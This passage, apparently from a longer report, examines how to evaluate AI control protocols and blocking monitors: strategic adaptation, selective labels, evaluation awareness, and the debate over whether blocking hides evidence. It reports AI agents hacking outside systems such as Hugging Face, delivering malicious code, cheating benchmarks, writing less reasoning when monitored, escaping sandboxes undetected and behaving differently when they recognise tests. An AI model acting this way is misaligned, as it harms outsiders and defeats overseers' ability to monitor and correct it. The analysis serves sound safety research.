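An AI control protocol is a set of safeguards meant to keep a model's use safe even if the model works against them. The monitor in the running example could be part of one. The company would then have to allow for the possibility that the model chooses its actions partly based on what it expects the safeguards to do. An evaluator can work out which of the earlier methods would fail in that case without knowing whether the model behaves this way.

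| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | How a strategic model could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | Silent running, old logs, lenient reviewers | It behaves well until a rare opportunity arises |
| The cases don't depend on the rule | Reweighting, testing a new threshold | It proposes different actions under a different rule |
| A released or simulated case resembles a real one | Random release, branching | It recognises the test and acts differently |
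| Harm is frequent enough to count | Random release, comparing incident rates | It attempts harm very rarely, but the attempts are serious |

Adaptation by the model distorts estimates of needless blocks least, because most of what agents do is ordinary work. Random release of blocked actions also remains fairly reliable if the software decides in secret, after the agent proposes an action, whether to release it. The agent then can't choose a different action for the released cases. But an agent that knows 5% of blocked actions go ahead may propose more actions that would normally be blocked.

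### Rare harm and unrepresentative records

Suppose agents propose 100,000 actions in a month and none would do harm. If every action carries the same risk, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the risk per action is below about 3 in 100,000. That limit doesn't apply to a model that would attempt harm only in circumstances that never arose during the month.

Even without strategic behaviour, the rate of severe incidents is hard to estimate because it depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. But Anthropic had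 found three of the four in a set of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests where it believed Claude could have reached the internet, which is about 1 in 47,000.

Neither rate is much use for predicting the next incident. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, so they are closer to one event than to four independent ones.

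### When the control changes what the agent does

The earlier estimate that a threshold of 0.70 would cut the month's harms from 10 to 6 assumed that agents would keep proposing the same actions. If the four agents whose harmful actions the threshold blocked switched to other harmful actions that scored below 0.70, all 10 harms would still occur, and the company would have added 596 needless blocks.

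Models already react to some controls. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when the company told them they were being monitored. An evaluator who tested a reasoning monitor on agents that didn't know about it would probably overrate the monitor.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives a mathematical model of this feedback. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the cases that arise. Let φ be the rule in force when the data was collected, θ the rule under evaluation, and D(φ) the distribution of cases that arise under φ. With X for a case's record, Y for its outcome and ℓ for the loss, the expected loss is

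J(φ, θ) = E_D(φ)[ℓ(X, Y, θ)].

A company can at best estimate J(φ, θ) from old logs, but if it adopts θ, its loss will be J(θ, θ). If the loss is the number of harms in the month, J(0.80, 0.70) is 6 in the example and J(0.70, 0.70) is 10. The paper calls this difference of 4 the performative gap.

Developers often respond to such changes by retraining the rule on the latest data. If they can see every outcome, earlier research shows that repeated retraining settles on a stable rule, provided that

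η = εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε limits how far the cases shift when the rule changes, β limits how sharply the slope of the loss changes from case to case, and γ measures the curvature of the loss. A stable rule is the best rule for the cases it produces.

Selective labels break this guarantee, because the rule also determines which outcomes the developer sees. The paper's main negative result is that one round of retraining on the visible outcomes can miss the right rule by the full width of the allowed range, even if nobody adapts. In a version of its example, every loan applicant would repay, 90% belong to one group and 10% to another, and the lender's rule has a single parameter that favours the small group when positive. If the lender could see every outcome, the best setting would be zero. A lender that starts with any positive setting accepts only the small group, sees that they all repay, and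 raises the parameter to its maximum.

The proposed remedy is to assume something close to the worst about the unseen cases. For each one, the developer states a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the probability of the outcome, and trains on a loss at least as large as any that these limits allow. For a standard model with a linear score, one round of retraining then differs from retraining with full information by at most

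(R/γ) × E[(1 − O)(u − l)],

where O is 1 if the outcome is visible and R limits the size of the recorded features. If κ is the largest such difference for any rule, the rule's long-run distance from the stable one is at most κ/(1 − η). With κ = 0.1, that limit is 0.2 when η is 0.5 and 1.0 when η is 0.9. The same gaps in the data can therefore do five times as much damage when the cases react more strongly to the rule.

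In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this method came closer to the stable rule than any alternative did. The doubly robust estimator diverged, perhaps because a fixed threshold violates its assumptions.

The guarantee would be hard to rely on for a control protocol. It requires that small changes in the rule cause only small changes in the cases, but a strategic model might behave the same way under many thresholds and then switch abruptly at one. Setting narrow limits on the unseen outcomes also requires knowing how quickly risk changes between similar cases, and accepted cases alone can't show this when the threshold is fixed. In one experiment, the researchers estimated this rate by accepting a few applicants at random. A stable rule may also be a poor one, since retraining might stop changing a monitor only because the remaining harm never reaches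 its training data.

Comparing two versions of a control on random halves of accounts measures some adaptation, but not the effect of blocking on later training, because both halves use the same model. To measure that effect, developers would have to train two copies of the model, one with blocking during training and one without.

### Test recognition and evidence from sandboxes

Test recognition, also called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. It matters most for branching, because an agent that recognises the safe copy may act differently than it would have in the real system.

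Recent models very often raise the possibility that they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In one of AISI's tests, according to 凤凰网, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated or that it behaved differently as a result.

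If recognising a test does change an agent's behaviour, it could greatly distort an estimate of harm. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 blocked actions in a sandbox, and 100 of them would have done harm outside it. If the agent recognises the sandbox in 96% of runs and never does harm in those, the evaluator will find about 4 harmful actions. If it instead treats the sandbox as unreal and does harm in 40% of those runs, the evaluator will find about 196. The evaluator could look only at the other 4% of runs, but that would leave about 20 cases, and the agent might have recognised the test in some of them without writing it down.

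Tests could plausibly understate or overstate how often a model would misbehave. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded whether they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of alignment (how reliably a model acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs and stated in 89% that its tools' results were fabricated, so its rate may overstate how often it would try on the real internet.

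Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, and true and false descriptions of that purpose moved them in opposite directions.

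On the other hand, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that adding one sentence, which said that the benchmark measured agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% in an environment designed to tempt it. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment. It may also fit with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added sentence hints at the benchmark's purpose. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the sentence, so its cheating rate outside a test could be above 34%.

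Developers' reports don't yet give evaluators enough information to correct for models recognizing that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found test recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The company gave little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

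An evaluator can estimate part of the effect of test recognition by restoring the same saved state many times and randomly varying the clues that the model is being tested. If the results hardly change, the sandbox evidence becomes more credible. If they change a lot, the evaluator should report the range of results instead of choosing the most realistic-looking version. This check can't rule out that the model recognizes the test equally often in every version.

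### The argument that blocking destroys evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they did this autonomously, in the middle of safety testing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Some critics of blocking monitors concluded that it was fortunate no such monitor had stopped the agents. Their argument has three premises:

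1. Blocking ends the most informative runs. Serious misbehaviour can build up over many steps, from exploring a system to finding a flaw to attacking an outside company, and an early block hides everything after it.
2. Training may then favour models that hide problems. If developers also block actions during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful runs, models that misbehave openly will do badly and models that conceal it may not.
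3. Developers learn less about how misaligned their models are, meaning how far the models depart from what the developers intended. Good controls also make a misaligned model easier to tolerate, so developers have less reason to fix it.

The critics conclude that companies should ideally leave blocking monitors off until models are capable enough to pose a risk of taking over. They accept that no company will do so.

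The premise about lost information is sound, since it describes the selective-labels problem. The premise about training holds only if blocks affect what the model learns. A monitor used only after training does not affect this unless developers later train on the monitor's log. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning shows that training can hide signs of a problem, but that case involved penalizing text rather than blocking actions.

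The critics illustrate the trade-off with invented probabilities, which show what developers would need to measure but give no evidence about whether to block. With blocking, the risk of an incident that kills ten people is 0.0001%, and developers have a 10% chance of discovering that a model is capable of causing one. Without blocking, the risk is 0.01% and the chance of discovery is 90%. If one model in ten is that dangerous, not blocking would be worthwhile even if it took 80 extra discoveries to save one life. But if the risk without blocking is 1%, and developers who block still discover 80% of dangerous models, each extra discovery would have to save ten lives to justify not blocking.

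As a compromise, the critics propose that companies keep blocking actions but rate the severity of each one they block. If the rating is high enough, the company would play out the whole run in a simulation or under human supervision. The critics also want safety assessments to describe this method and the worst simulated incidents.

This would recover some of the lost evidence without the harm, although the results could be distorted if the model recognises the test. The severity rating is another weak point, because an action that looks minor may be an early step towards something serious. Suppose the monitor's company rates 50 of its 500 blocked actions as severe and plays out all of them. It could also play out a random 50 of the other 450, counting each as nine, to estimate how often blocking a minor-looking action prevented serious harm. The critics say that properly investigating a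 single incident now takes weeks or months, so the company would have to automate most of this work.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three contributors to METR's report, had answered an earlier version of the argument before the incident. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the best way to gather evidence of danger were to avoid looking for it, and expected people to react similarly to a caught attempt and a successful one. An attempt is strong evidence about a model. The log of a blocked attack records everything the agent did up to that point, which is often enough to show what it was trying to do.

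The critics reply that the Hugging Face incident has proved Greenblatt wrong. In their view, OpenAI would have kept a blocked attempt to itself, and the public would have dismissed it as marketing. The reports by METR and Axios support the critics' account of the attack, but they can't confirm how OpenAI and the public would have responded to a block, because that outcome is counterfactual.

AISI's own incident offers a partial comparison. Mythos 5's attempted attack on a software project caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026), but the institute still paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests until it had restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A failed attack can therefore lead to major changes, though this one reached real people, which a blocked attempt would not have done.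 Because the changes included more monitoring, an incident that reveals one problem can also lead to controls that hide the next.

Harm that nobody blocks can go unnoticed too. One of the four incidents Anthropic found dated from January 2026, but the company didn't identify it until August. Learning from an incident also takes a good investigation. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that OpenAI's own report left most of the important questions unanswered and that METR's revealed far more. If companies had to share blocked runs, outside investigators could examine those as well, which would address the critics' worry about secrecy without letting attacks succeed.

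Real incidents also harm people who never agreed to take part. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's test subject, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5's actions in AISI's tests also affected outsiders. Random release has the same problem, but a company can limit the harm in advance by choosing which actions to release and how many, whereas nobody sets such a limit when a monitor is off.

### What a worst-case test can establish

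A model's ordinary behaviour in a test may not match its behaviour in use, so an evaluator can run a worst-case test that doesn't rely on the model's inclinations. People or models deliberately try to defeat the control, and the evaluator counts how often they succeed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this kind of adversarial testing as a separate source of evidence from standard tests and from monitoring during training and deployment.

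Suppose testers get 30 of 100 harmful actions past the monitor. Allowing for chance, the monitor's miss rate against these testers is at most about 40%. The next table shows what this implies for different numbers of harmful attempts in a month, assuming blocked agents do no harm by another route.

| Harmful attempts in the month | Most that would get through, on average | Fewest that the monitor would stop, on average |
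|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 110 | 44 | 66 |

The test gives a limit for each row but doesn't show which row applies. The number of harms averted depends on how often agents attempt harm, which the test doesn't measure because the testers were assigned to attempt it every time. In the running example, agents made 110 attempts and 10 got through, well within the limit of 44. The same monitor, with the same test score, would avert no harms in a month with no attempts.

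The limit holds only if the testers are at least as good at defeating the control as the deployed model would be, really try, and have the same access and tools as the model. If a blocked agent can keep trying, its chance of succeeding at least once during the task can be much higher than the limit for a single attempt. With a 40% chance of success each time, three independent attempts have a 78% chance of at least one success.

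One AISI experiment shows why the choice of denominator matters. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网 reports, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The 45% is the relevant figure for a worst-case limit, because a model working against the control wouldn't refuse. Neither figure estimates how often the model would try to escape in ordinary use.

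Worst-case limits also become outdated as models improve. In the same report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning could therefore pass a worst-case test with one model and miss much more with the next, which can do harder tasks without writing out its reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. In the sandbox experiment, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.
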